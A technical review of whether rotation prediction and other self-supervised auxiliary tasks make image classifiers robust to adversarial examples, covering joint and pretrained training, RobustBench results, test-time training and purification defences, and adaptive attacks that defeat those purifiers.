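For each training image $x$ with label $y$, the program first looks for a harmful change. It starts from a random point within the budget of 8/255 and takes ten PGD steps of about 2 levels each, trying to raise the classification loss and the rotation loss together:

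$$x' \approx \arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big[-\log p(y \mid x') + L_{\text{rot}}(x')\big].$$

To compute the rotation loss, the program turns the attacked image to all four angles. The same small change therefore has to mislead the class head on the upright image and the rotation head at every angle. The program then updates the network's weights to reduce the same joint loss as in ordinary training with a rotation head, but on the attacked image:

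$$L(x,y) = -\log p(y \mid x') + 0.5\,L_{\text{rot}}(x').$$

Suppose the attack has lowered the probability of "horse" to 40%, and the rotation head assigns 50% to the correct angle for each rotation. The training loss is the classification loss of 0.92 plus half the rotation loss of 0.69, or about 1.26. The network can reduce it by raising the probability of "horse" or of the correct angles. Without the rotation term, this is the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues.

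During testing, the attack targets only the class head. This is fair because an attacker who wants a wrong label gains nothing by fooling the rotation head. The table shows the accuracy of a small Wide Residual Network on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 84.2% | 44.8% |
| Adversarial, with rotation head | 83.5% | 50.4% |

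The rotation head raised accuracy on attacked images by 5.6 points and lowered accuracy on clean images by 0.7 points. The network still misclassified about half of the attacked images. The head helped more against stronger attacks, and it let the network withstand image changes up to 11% larger at the same accuracy.

Attacks of 20 and 100 steps gave the same results, so a longer search of the same kind wouldn't have done more damage. But PGD can also fail because a defence makes the gradients misleading, even though harmful changes to the image exist. To check for this, Hendrycks and colleagues tried SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from the network's responses to randomly altered images. They noticed no loss of performance but give no figures.

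The benefit was much smaller when they started from a stronger defence. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training from 2019, separates accuracy on clean images from stability under attack:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[-\log p(y \mid x) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big[p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x+\delta)\big]\Big].$$

The logarithm rewards correct answers on clean images. The divergence measures how far an attack can move the class probabilities, regardless of the correct label, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. Adding rotation prediction to TRADES raised robust accuracy by only 1.22 points. The combination was 7.79 points better than ordinary adversarial training, so TRADES alone gained about 6.6 points. Much of the rotation head's benefit to ordinary adversarial training therefore seems to overlap with the benefit of TRADES.

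### Shape, texture and damaged images

Hendrycks and colleagues explain the benefit with their zebra argument, that a network can identify a zebra from its stripes but can't use them to tell which way up the animal is. Rotation prediction should therefore make the network rely more on shape, which small pixel changes presumably disturb less than texture.

Their best evidence for this comes from a test without an attacker. They trained networks normally on CIFAR-10 and tested them on images with nineteen kinds of damage, such as noise, blur, frost and JPEG compression, each at five strengths. Adding a rotation head raised average accuracy from 72.3% to 76.9%. Accuracy improved most on Gaussian noise (11.6 points) and glass blur (11.4 points), and fell slightly only on JPEG compression.

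A rotation head also gives the network many more images to learn from, which alone might have helped. As a control, Hendrycks and colleagues added rotated images to the classifier's training set without training the network to predict the angle. Average accuracy on damaged images fell to 63.7%, so the benefit comes from predicting the angle and not from the rotated images.

The control is harsh, though, because the class head must recognise upside-down trucks that never appear in the test. Moon and colleagues found that such training also lowers accuracy on undamaged images, but only by about 2 points. The control rules out extra images as the explanation, but it doesn't show that the network has switched from texture to shape.

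Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) tested that more directly in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They used pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a knife with elephant skin. A network's shape bias is the share of shape answers among answers that match either the shape or the texture. They trained one network on class labels and another on rotations, then froze the early layers of each and trained a new classifier on top.

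With ResNet-50, shape bias was 21.9% after training on labels and 32.3% after training on rotations. With AlexNet, an older design, the figures were 29.8% and 47.0%. Merely adding rotated images to ordinary training barely changed shape bias, from 19.5% to 19.4%. These results agree with the control by Hendrycks and colleagues. Hermann and colleagues suggest that a texture that looks the same at every angle doesn't help predict rotations.

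But the ResNet-50 network's shape bias increased mainly because it recognised textures less often. Its correct shape answers rose only from 13.5% after training on labels to 14.2% after training on rotations, while its correct texture answers fell from 48.2% to 29.8%. The rotation-trained network was also much worse at classifying ordinary photographs, with an accuracy of 44.4% compared with 75.8% for the label-trained network. All these networks still followed texture more often than shape. Changing the training images had a larger effect, as distorted colours, blur, noise and less severe cropping raised shape bias to as much as 62.2%.

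A stronger preference for shape also may not make a network robust. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) reports that training first on edge maps, which contain only outlines, increased shape bias but didn't consistently improve robustness to damaged images. Other tasks that need no human labels don't necessarily reduce the preference for texture either. In *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (2020), most networks trained on such tasks still strongly preferred texture. The shape argument is a plausible part of the explanation, but most of the evidence for it comes from networks that were not adversarially trained.

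Rotation prediction also helps when some human labels are wrong, because the program that rotates the images supplies correct rotation labels. This benefit doesn't depend on the shape argument. Hendrycks and colleagues replaced varying shares of the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones, trained a network on rotations alone, and then trained it on both rotation prediction and classification. Average error fell from 27.4% to 21.8%. On CIFAR-100 it fell from 52.6% to 47.4%, slightly better than the 48.3% of a method designed for wrong labels, which also needed trusted labels for 5% of the images. When all the labels were correct, however, the network trained with rotations made slightly more errors than the one trained without them.

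### Where the gain against attacks comes from

Hendrycks and colleagues added both a task for the network to learn and a target for the attack during training. In *On visual self-supervision and its effect on model robustness*, Kucer, Oyen and Kenyon (2021) tried to separate the effects of these two changes. They used a different network, ResNet-18, and made one randomly rotated copy of each training image. The class head learned from attacked upright images, while the rotation head learned from the rotated copies in one of three ways.

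With clean copies, the program attacks only the upright images. With attacked copies, it also attacks the rotated images, but only to raise the classification loss. With a joint attack, it changes the images to raise both the classification loss and the rotation-prediction loss. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy for networks trained with a budget of 8/255, and includes a joint attack with a jigsaw task in place of rotation prediction.

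| Training | Clean | Attack at 4/255 | Attack at 8/255 | Attack at 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 85.46% | 66.98% | 44.69% | 34.60% |
| Rotations, clean copies | 86.59% | 68.71% | 44.51% | 33.89% |
| Rotations, attacked copies | 86.24% | 68.96% | 45.77% | 35.54% |
| Rotations, joint attack | 84.61% | 68.61% | 48.11% | 38.76% |
| Jigsaw, joint attack | 83.90% | 67.91% | 47.57% | 37.66% |

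Clean copies raised accuracy on clean images and against weak attacks, but not against attacks at the full training budget. Against stronger attacks, the network did slightly worse than one trained without a rotation task. The drop in accuracy was much larger when Kucer and colleagues limited the $\ell_2$ size of the attack (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) instead of the change to each pixel. With a training budget of 0.5, clean copies lowered accuracy from 64.46% to 62.17% at that budget and from 34.05% to 28.80% at twice the budget. Giving the rotation loss more weight made the drop larger.

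The result shows why a defence should be tested at more than one attack strength. For the network with clean copies, the rotation task appears to improve robustness at 4/255 but reduce it at 10/255.

The joint attack gave the most robust network, which gained 3.4 points at 8/255 and 4.2 points at 10/255 but lost 0.85 points on clean images. Hendrycks and colleagues found a similar trade-off. Training with a larger budget might have a similar effect, so it would be a useful comparison.

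The two teams disagree about whether the attack must target the rotation head during training. Hendrycks and colleagues retrained their network with attacks on the class head alone and report similar performance, so they consider the rotation loss itself the crucial part. In Kucer and colleagues' experiments, the same change reduced robust accuracy from 48.11% to 45.77%, which removed about two thirds of the gain.

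Differences in method might explain this. Hendrycks and colleagues attack an image and then rotate the result to all four angles, so even when the attack ignores the rotation head, that head learns from the changes that fooled the classifier. Kucer and colleagues attack the rotated copy separately and use only one angle per image. The two groups also use different networks. Hendrycks and colleagues give no numbers for their comparison, so we can't tell how large a difference they would have considered similar.

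Some of the differences are also small enough that they could be due to chance. Kucer and colleagues report two robust accuracies for adversarial training without rotations or pretraining, 44.69% and 44.01%. That 0.68-point gap isn't much smaller than the 1.08-point gain from attacked copies. The gain from the joint attack is several times larger, so it is less likely to be due to chance.

In the jigsaw task, a program cuts the image into a grid and rearranges the pieces in one of several fixed orders, and the network has to identify the order. Training with this task gave a robust accuracy of 47.57%, only 0.54 percentage points below rotation prediction. Kucer and colleagues conclude that there is nothing special about rotations. The shape argument could still hold, since a network can use the shape of a horse to work out where its head belongs, but the result shows that a successful defence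 doesn't require knowing which way up an object is.

Kucer and colleagues attribute the gain to the variety of the attacks. In their view, training against attacks on both losses makes the network robust to several objectives, much as training against a collection of attackers would. Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020) make a related argument about multitask networks in general in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*. In their experiments, training a network on several tasks at once made it more robust even to attacks on only one of them. This account explains why jigsaws and rotations have similar effects, but not why Hendrycks and colleagues found the joint attack unnecessary.

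Other transformation tasks also improve robustness. *Mixture of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) combines several auxiliary tasks and uses the training settings of Hendrycks and colleagues. Under a PGD attack, adversarial training alone reached 46.5% accuracy, and adding auxiliary tasks raised this by 6.26 points on average. Most of the mixtures did no better than LoRot, a task from Moon and colleagues that rotates only part of the image.

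The best kind of training depends on what a user wants to protect against. Kucer and colleagues compared networks they had trained against $\ell_2$ attacks. On images with natural damage, average accuracy was 78.36% without a rotation task, 80.23% with a rotation task on clean copies and 76.52% with a joint attack. When they also attacked the damaged images, accuracy was 35.83% without a rotation task and 38.33% with the joint attack. The rotation task can therefore help with both problems, but the version that helped most against attacks lowered accuracy on images with only natural damage.

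### Learning rotations first

A network can also learn rotations before it learns classes. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness*, first pretrain a network on an auxiliary task that needs no human labels. They then keep its early layers as a starting point and train the whole network on class labels. They test three auxiliary tasks: rotations, jigsaws, and Selfie, in which the network chooses the correct patch to fill a hole in an image.

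Without pretraining, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 reached 84.72% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 47.22% under a PGD attack. The table shows results for the same adversarial training after pretraining with clean or attacked images.

| Pretraining task | Clean accuracy, clean pretraining | Robust accuracy, clean pretraining | Clean accuracy, attacked pretraining | Robust accuracy, attacked pretraining |
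|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations | 86.66% | 50.95% | 85.66% | 50.40% |
| Jigsaw | 85.18% | 50.94% | 84.50% | 49.61% |
| Selfie | 85.56% | 50.42% | 86.02% | 51.05% |

All three tasks raised robust accuracy by about 2 to 4 points. Rotation prediction also raised accuracy on clean images, which it didn't do in joint training. Attacking the images during pretraining made little difference. It helped slightly with Selfie and hurt slightly with rotations and jigsaws, so most of the benefit came from the auxiliary task itself.

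Pretraining can't replace adversarial training on the class labels. After pretraining on attacked rotated images, Chen and colleagues trained the whole network on clean labelled images, and its robust accuracy fell to zero. When they froze the early layers and trained only the later ones on clean images, robust accuracy was 18.22%. Pretraining does shorten the adversarial training that follows, from 99 passes through the data to about 45 when the pretraining task is rotation prediction. This count leaves out the pretraining passes, so pretraining saves computation only if the pretrained network can be reused.

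Averaging the predictions of three networks, each pretrained on a different task, gave the best accuracy, with 86.04% on clean images and 54.64% under attack. The networks have partly different weaknesses. Attacks made against the network pretrained on rotation prediction fooled it on 49.60% of the images, but fooled the other two on fewer than 40%. Averaging three networks takes three times as much computation as using one, so this result doesn't isolate the value of the pretraining tasks.

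Chen and colleagues compared rotation pretraining with the joint training of Hendrycks and colleagues. Pretraining scored 1.97 points higher on clean images and 0.74 points lower under PGD. It scored 1.03 to 6.53 points higher against all twelve kinds of attack that neither network had trained on. A user who knows exactly what attack to expect might therefore choose joint training, but pretraining looks better if the attack is uncertain.

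A network that learns rotations alongside classes may gain little from also learning them beforehand. In tests by Kucer and colleagues, pretraining on rotated images under $\ell_2$ attacks raised robust accuracy from 44.01% to 45.91% when ordinary adversarial training followed. But when the later training included rotations and a joint attack, accuracy was 48.11% without pretraining and 47.37% with it. Pretraining under attacks with the usual per-pixel limit didn't help in either case.

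### What remains under stronger attacks

Most of these figures come from PGD, and a stronger attack could lower them. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack, which combines four attacks, including one that uses no gradients, and needs no manual tuning. A network gets credit for an image only if it classifies the image correctly under all four attacks. RobustBench also lowers a network's score when someone finds a better attack on it.

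The leaderboard doesn't include the rotation-trained network of Hendrycks and colleagues, so it provides no check on that network's 50.4%. The closest entry is the three-network average of Chen and colleagues. AutoAttack lowered its robust accuracy from 54.64% to 51.56%. This drop of about 3 points is too small for the auxiliary tasks to have merely hidden the gradients, but it is about as large as the gain from pretraining a single network. The leaderboard has no score for the same networks without pretraining, so it can't show how much of that gain remains under AutoAttack.

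Contrastive learning has also outperformed the older tasks in adversarial robustness, as it did in anomaly detection. *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* (2021) compares several kinds of robust pretraining under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Its contrastive method, AdvCL, outperformed Chen and colleagues' pretraining on all three of their tasks together.

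The next table shows where these methods stood on RobustBench in April 2026, with a budget of 8/255 or very slightly less. The networks differ greatly in size, so comparing their results doesn't isolate the effect of the training methods.

| Method | Network | Clean accuracy | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
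| Three pretrained networks, Chen and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 86.04% | 51.56% |
| TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Adversarial training, stopped early | WideResNet-34-20 | 85.34% | 53.42% |
| 100 million synthetic images | PreActResNet-18 | 87.35% | 58.50% |
| 50 million synthetic images | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 300 million synthetic images | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

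The entry with early stopping uses a simpler remedy that rotation prediction should have to beat. If adversarial training goes on too long, the network overfits, which means it fits its training images more closely while its robust accuracy on new images falls. Stopping earlier avoids this without an additional task. An auxiliary task can also reduce overfitting, so part of the gain from predicting rotations might disappear in a comparison with early stopping.

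The best recent results come from larger networks and from adding large numbers of synthetic training images. A 2024 method called Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss reached 57.09% without synthetic images and 67.73% with 20 million of them, on networks of roughly similar size. A 2021 method that used one million synthetic images reached 56.66% on a small network and 64.58% on a very large one.

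None of the ten highest entries relies on predicting rotations. Hendrycks and colleagues reported their 5.6-point gain for a small network trained on the standard 50,000 images, and it is unclear how much a rotation head would add to a large network trained on hundreds of millions. It might still be useful to someone who can't afford to train at that scale.

AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. MeanSparse, which modifies a network after adversarial training, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, the highest of any entry, but a more suitable attack lowered this to 73.10%, so it ranks second.

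In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared the 98 adversarially trained networks on this leaderboard with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The adversarially trained networks had an average robust accuracy of 53.44%, and their accuracy on clean images was on average 7.59 points lower. The rotation-trained network of Hendrycks and colleagues was 11.3 points less accurate on clean images than its ordinary counterpart, but only 0.7 points of this loss came from the rotation head and the rest came from adversarial training. The newest networks Bunzel counted date from 2024, so the leaderboard may not include the best methods of 2026.

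Training without labels might also make networks more robust without any adversarial training. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) compared seven networks trained this way with one trained on labels. The seven used contrastive learning or related methods, and none learned by predicting rotations. On ImageNet, many different attacks reduced the label-trained network's accuracy from 76.1% to an average of 34.5%. The accuracy of MoCoV3, the best of the seven, fell from 74.6% to an average of 40.5%.

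Çağatan and colleagues conclude that networks trained without labels are generally more robust on ImageNet, though three of the seven were less accurate under attack than the label-trained network. The advantage also narrowed considerably when the team trained all the layers further for a new classification task. When they used the networks to outline objects, every network lost about three quarters of its score under attack.

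These averages include attacks that apply the same change to every image, which are usually weaker than a separate PGD search for each image. The networks aren't comparable with the adversarially trained ones on RobustBench, and their results don't suggest that an auxiliary task can replace adversarial training. Neither do the rotation experiments by Chen and colleagues, in which every network trained only on clean images had a robust accuracy of zero under PGD, with or without rotation pretraining.

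## The case for using the auxiliary loss to undo attacks at test time

Hendrycks and colleagues used the rotation head during adversarial training to make a classifier more robust, but did not use it to classify images afterwards. Other researchers use an auxiliary task at test time, on images that may have been attacked. They assume that anything that disrupts the classifier also disrupts the auxiliary task, because both depend on the same features. An attack that makes the class head mistake a horse for a truck should also make the rotation head worse at predicting how the image is rotated.

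Unlike the classification loss, the rotation loss can be computed at test time because it doesn't require the correct class label. If the two losses rise and fall together, reducing the rotation loss could repair the classification.

### Rotation accuracy as a substitute for labels

Natural changes to images, such as fog or a different camera, offer a first test of this premise. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2021), in *What Does Rotation Prediction Tell Us about Classifier Accuracy*, trained networks with a class head and a rotation head and compared the two heads' accuracy on hundreds of altered test sets. They made 500 sets for CIFAR-10. The images in 75 of these had noise, blur or other damage at one of five strengths, and the images in the rest had three random changes, for example to brightness or sharpness.

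The network classified images badly on the same test sets where it predicted rotations badly. The correlation between the two accuracies was 0.977 on CIFAR-10, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. It was between 0.91 and 0.95 on CIFAR-100, depending on the network, and 0.883 on photographs of everyday scenes from twelve COCO classes.

Deng and colleagues then fitted a straight line to these points and used it to estimate accuracy on new test sets without labels.

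| Training data | New test set | True accuracy | Estimate from rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | Caltech | 92.6% | 90.7% |
| COCO | Pascal | 86.4% | 89.3% |
| COCO | ImageNet | 87.8% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 88.2% | 91.9% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | House numbers (SVHN) | 23.1% | 24.8% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Other handwritten digits (USPS) | 65.5% | 53.1% |

The estimates are good enough to distinguish a classifier that still works from one that has failed, but they are less reliable for small changes in accuracy. CIFAR-10.1 is a set of 2,000 new images collected by following the original CIFAR-10 procedure as closely as possible. The network's accuracy fell by 6.6 points, from 94.75% on the original test images to about 88% on the new ones, but the estimate implied a fall of only 2.9 points. Counting the images with a top class probability above 0.9 gave a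 closer estimate of 86.9%, although the same rule was far off on the USPS digits, with an estimate of 30.4%.

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten ways of predicting accuracy without labels, using 1,444 trained models and 29 test sets. It left out the rotation method because that method requires training the network specially. The closest method it tested scores a classifier on whether it gives altered copies of an image the same label. For each test set, the study compared the models' ranking by this score with their ranking by true accuracy. The correlation was 0.82 on damaged CIFAR-10 images and 0.77 on CIFAR-10.1, but only 0.24 on DomainNet, which mixes photographs with sketches, paintings and other styles. On chest X-rays from one group of patients it was −0.79, so models with better scores tended to be less accurate.

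Most of the ten methods worked well on artificial damage but poorly on many natural changes. Deng and colleagues fitted their line to artificially altered images, so rotation accuracy may also work poorly on many natural changes.

A correlation between averages is also weaker evidence than a defence needs, because undoing an attack requires the two losses to be linked for the individual image under attack. A network could do badly on both tasks in fog even if the photographs it misclassifies aren't the ones whose rotation it gets wrong.

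### Adjusting the network to each new image

*Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses the link to adapt a network to each image. The network has shared early layers and two branches, one for predicting classes and one for predicting rotations. When a new image arrives, the program makes cropped and mirrored copies, rotates them, and takes ten gradient steps on the shared layers to reduce the rotation loss. The adjusted network then classifies the image, and the program restores the original weights before the next one.

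Whether this helps depends on the gradients of the two losses. If $\theta$ stands for the shared weights and $\eta$ for the step size, a small step on the rotation loss changes the classification loss as follows:

$$L_{\text{cls}}(\theta - \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{rot}}) \approx L_{\text{cls}}(\theta) - \eta\,\langle \nabla L_{\text{cls}}, \nabla L_{\text{rot}} \rangle.$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the products. If the result is positive, the two gradients point in broadly similar directions and the step lowers the classification loss, but if it is negative, the step makes the classification worse. Sun and colleagues prove a version of this for convex losses, which have no misleading local minima. Neural networks don't meet that condition, so they also measured how well the gradients aligned on 75 damaged versions of the CIFAR-10 test set. The correlation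 between this alignment and the improvement in accuracy was 0.93.

On CIFAR-10.1, the error rate was 17.4% for an ordinary network, 16.7% for one trained with a rotation branch, and 15.9% with test-time training, which also adjusts the network to each image. On the original test set, the last two error rates were 8.1% and about 7.9%, so test-time training recovered only a small part of the accuracy lost on the new images. On video frames from seven classes, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 45.2%. It rose 11 points for ships but did not improve for airplanes, probably because their orientation is often impossible to judge against an empty sky.

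The gains on severely damaged images were much larger when the program kept its adjustments from one image to the next. This often lowered the error rate by more than 10 points compared with a fixed network that had the same rotation branch. But it relies on successive images having similar damage, as when a camera films in fog. An attacker usually computes a separate change for every image, so the smaller gains from adjusting to each image separately are a better guide to what a defence might achieve.

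Later work has used other auxiliary tasks. In *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* (2022), for example, the network fills in hidden parts of the image. *Learning from Another Angle* (2026) uses rotations again, this time to adapt models that handle both images and text. The model receives an image and a rotated copy, and must state the direction of the rotation, a rough range and the exact angle. After eight gradient steps on a small set of added weights, it answers the user's question about the original image.

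The four models tested gained between 0.1 and 2.0 points on MMVet, a set of open-ended questions about images. The largest gain raised a model's score from 42.6 to 44.6. *Learning from Another Angle* also reports that blur hurt the adapted model less than the original in five of six settings, and interprets this as a sign that the adapted model relies more on spatial structure. Its main example doesn't support this, because one strong blur lowered the adapted model's score by 7.1 points (from 62.5 to 55.4) and the original's by 6.8 (from 61.8 to 55.0).

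### Adjusting the image instead

None of these tests included adversarial attacks. *Online Adversarial Purification Based on Self-Supervised Learning* (Shi, Holtz and Mishne, 2021) applied the same premise to attacked images. Its method, SOAP, changes the image before classifying it, which is known as purification, and leaves the network's weights unchanged.

The network first learns the classes and an auxiliary task together, without adversarial training. At test time, the program starts with a correction $\delta$ of zero and repeats the step

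$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(\delta - \gamma\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L_{\text{aux}}(x_{\text{adv}} + \delta)),\, -\epsilon_{\text{pfy}},\, \epsilon_{\text{pfy}}\big).$$

Here $x_{\text{adv}}$ is the attacked image, $L_{\text{aux}}$ the auxiliary loss and $\gamma$ the step size. The clip keeps the correction to each pixel value within the purifier's own budget, $\epsilon_{\text{pfy}}$. The procedure works like PGD, but it lowers the auxiliary loss instead of raising the classification loss. One equation in the original work has a plus sign before $\gamma$, but the method needs the minus sign used in the work's step-by-step algorithm.

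The defender doesn't know how far the attacker changed the image, so SOAP tries several budgets and keeps the smallest one that gives the lowest auxiliary loss. Suppose the loss is 2.0 without purification, 1.1 with a budget of 4 levels, 0.5 with 8, 0.4 with 12 and still 0.4 with 16. SOAP then chooses 12. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, the loss typically stopped falling at a budget slightly above the attacker's. The small excess did no harm because they had trained the network on noisy images.

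The CIFAR-10 experiments tested two auxiliary tasks, rotation prediction and label consistency, which requires the classifier to respond the same way to two altered copies of an image. For rotations, training used the usual cross-entropy loss, but purification used the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, because cross-entropy made the program select budgets that were too small.

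The table shows the accuracy of the rotation variant under attacks with a budget of 8/255. The attacks target the classifier and do not account for the purifier.

| Network and defence | Clean images | One-step attack | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 90.54% | 15.42% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 74.23% | 47.43% | 42.11% |
| ResNet-18, rotation head without purification | 73.64% | 5.77% | 0.47% |
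| ResNet-18, rotation head with purification | 71.97% | 35.80% | 38.53% |
| Wide-ResNet-28, ordinary training | 95.13% | 14.82% | 0.00% |
| Wide-ResNet-28, adversarial training | 85.92% | 51.58% | 41.50% |
| Wide-ResNet-28, rotation head without purification | 88.68% | 30.21% | 8.52% |
| Wide-ResNet-28, rotation head with purification | 90.94% | 51.11% | 51.90% |

On the smaller network, purification by rotation did worse than adversarial training on both clean and attacked images. On the larger one, it did better on clean images and was 10.4 points ahead under PGD. On both networks, most of the resistance to PGD came from the purifier. Reducing the rotation loss restored many correct classifications, so the premise holds for an attacker who ignores the auxiliary task.

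The table also shows that both purified networks were less accurate under the one-step attack than under 20 steps of PGD, although a longer search should find changes that are at least as harmful. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* treats this pattern as a sign that a test has overestimated a defence's strength.

Shi and colleagues also tried an attacker who knows about the auxiliary task. This attacker looks for the image that maximises

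$$L_{\text{cls}}(x, y) - \beta\,L_{\text{aux}}(x).$$

With a positive $\beta$, the attack has to fool the classifier while keeping the auxiliary loss low, which should leave the purifier little loss to reduce. The purified accuracy of the rotation variant stayed about the same whatever the value of $\beta$. With label consistency, accuracy even rose as $\beta$ increased, because the extra term diverted the attack's optimisation from fooling the classifier. Shi and colleagues concluded that an attacker cannot easily benefit from knowing the defence, although they noted that rotation prediction was more sensitive to this attack than the other tasks.

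### Attacking the purifier

That attack takes the auxiliary loss into account but leaves out the purifier itself. It maximises the classification loss on the image before purification, while the classifier receives the image afterwards. If $\pi$ stands for the whole purification procedure, a fully adaptive attacker wants

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L_{\text{cls}}(\pi(x+\delta),\, y).$$

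The attacked image doesn't even have to fool the classifier at first, as long as it does so after purification.

The condition on gradients from test-time training explains how this can happen. Suppose an image has only two pixels, and raising the first by one level increases the classification loss by 0.03 while raising the second by one level reduces it by 0.01. If the rotation loss increases with both pixels, the purifier lowers both by one level, and the classification loss falls by 0.02. But if the rotation loss decreases with the first pixel and increases with the second, the purifier raises the first and lowers the second, which makes the attack worse by increasing the classification loss by 0.04. An attacker can search for images where purification has this effect.

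Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, carried out such attacks on nine defences that run an optimisation for every new image. The main difficulty is that the gradient has to pass through many purification steps, some of which have no useful gradient. A common solution is to run the purifier as usual but compute the gradient as if it had returned its input unchanged. For SOAP, Croce and colleagues also averaged the classifier's gradients over all the intermediate images the purifier produced. This pushes every image along the purifier's path towards a wrong class.

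After 1,000 steps of this attack, SOAP's robust accuracy was 3.7%. Without the purifier, the same classifier scored 0.0%. Shi and colleagues had reported 51.02% for SOAP, but that figure came from a one-step attack on the classifier alone. Croce and colleagues got 54.5% when they repeated that weaker test, so a mistake in running the defence is unlikely to explain the drop. They also found that SOAP took 518 times as long to classify an image as the classifier alone, although Shi and colleagues had called the extra computation "practically negligible per sample".

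These figures are for the label-consistency variant on the smaller network. Croce and colleagues chose this variant because it needs no additional network at test time and had the best results on CIFAR-10. They didn't test the rotation variant, so the 3.7% figure doesn't measure how well rotation prediction resists an adaptive attack.

Much of the result probably carries over to the rotation variant, though. The attack needs only the purifier's intermediate images and the classifier's gradients on them, and both are available in that variant. The smaller rotation-trained classifier is almost as fragile without its purifier, with an accuracy of 0.47% under PGD. A one-step attack also beat PGD on the rotation variant, which is a warning sign. A different auxiliary loss changes the purifier's path, which might make it harder or easier to exploit, and the larger network has a somewhat better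 accuracy of 8.52% under PGD without its purifier. But the accuracies of 38.53% and 51.90% were both measured with attacks that ignore the purifier, and there is little reason to expect either to hold against an attack that takes it into account.

Rotation prediction would also be slower than label consistency. Label consistency compares two copies of each image, so with five steps and the eleven budgets that Croce and colleagues counted, it requires 110 forward and backward passes per image. Rotation prediction uses four copies, so it would require 220.

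### Purification on top of adversarial training

SOAP's classifier has almost no resistance of its own, so the defence depends on the purifier. Mao, Chiquier and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision*, started instead with adversarially trained classifiers. They added a small network trained by contrastive learning on cropped and recoloured copies of images. Attacks on the classifier raised the contrastive loss even though they didn't target it. The purifier takes 40 steps to reduce this loss, with a perturbation limit twice the attacker's.

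For the strongest classifier, purification raised accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images from 62.30% to 64.64% under 50-step PGD, and from 60.90% to 63.83% under the C&W attack. Under AutoAttack, normally the hardest test, accuracy rose from 60.22% to 67.79%. Croce and colleagues traced this surprising last figure to AutoAttack's default of returning the original image when it can't fool a classifier. Mao and colleagues had run AutoAttack on the classifier without the purifier, so most of the supposedly attacked images that they then purified were clean.

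Mao and colleagues had considered an attacker who knows the defence, and argued that such an attacker is in a "lose-lose situation". Ignoring the contrastive loss lets the purifier undo the attack, while keeping that loss low uses part of the budget and weakens the attack on the classifier. In their tests, the attack that ignored the defence worked best. But their defence-aware attack, like that of Shi and colleagues, added a penalty on the auxiliary loss and left out the purifier.

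They also prove that restoring the correct answer to the auxiliary task raises the upper limit on the classifier's accuracy, if that answer carries information about the class that the attacked image lacks. But actual accuracy may not improve when the limit rises, and the proof assumes that purification restores the correct answer. An adaptive attacker can choose images that have a low auxiliary loss but are still misclassified.

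When Croce and colleagues attacked the purifier directly, accuracy fell to 58.4%, compared with 59.4% for the same classifier without it. The defence also used 407 times as much computation. Their computer could handle only 50 images at a time, down from the original 512, which may have weakened the purifier. They also allowed the attacker to change all the images in a batch, including those used for comparison. When they tested their own version of the defence, which kept the comparison images hidden, purification gave no improvement even against attacks aimed only at the classifier.

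The table also includes two other purifiers from the same evaluation. AID-Purifier trains a second network to recognise attacked images, then changes each input until that network classifies it as clean. The generative purifier adds noise to an image, then removes the noise with a model of natural images.

| Defence | Reported robust accuracy | Under adaptive attack | Same classifier without it | Inference time |
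|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOAP, label consistency | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Contrastive purifier | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| AID-Purifier | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Generative purifier | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

The generative purifier still had a real benefit, but ordinary adversarial training makes the classifier more robust without slowing it. Five of the nine defences started from a classifier that was already robust, and none of them improved it. Croce and colleagues still consider test-time defences promising, and suggest that the extra computation could become an advantage if it forced attackers to use even more.

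An attacker with access to the training data can also alter the images used for rotation prediction, though not the labels, which the program creates. So Mao and colleagues are only partly right that even the strongest adversary cannot manipulate the signals that come naturally with images. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) describes an attack that slightly alters these training images. The attack largely determined what the network learned, and the resulting features were poor for classifying even clean images. Adversarial training on the rotation task repaired much of the damage.

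### Flagging attacked images by inconsistent answers

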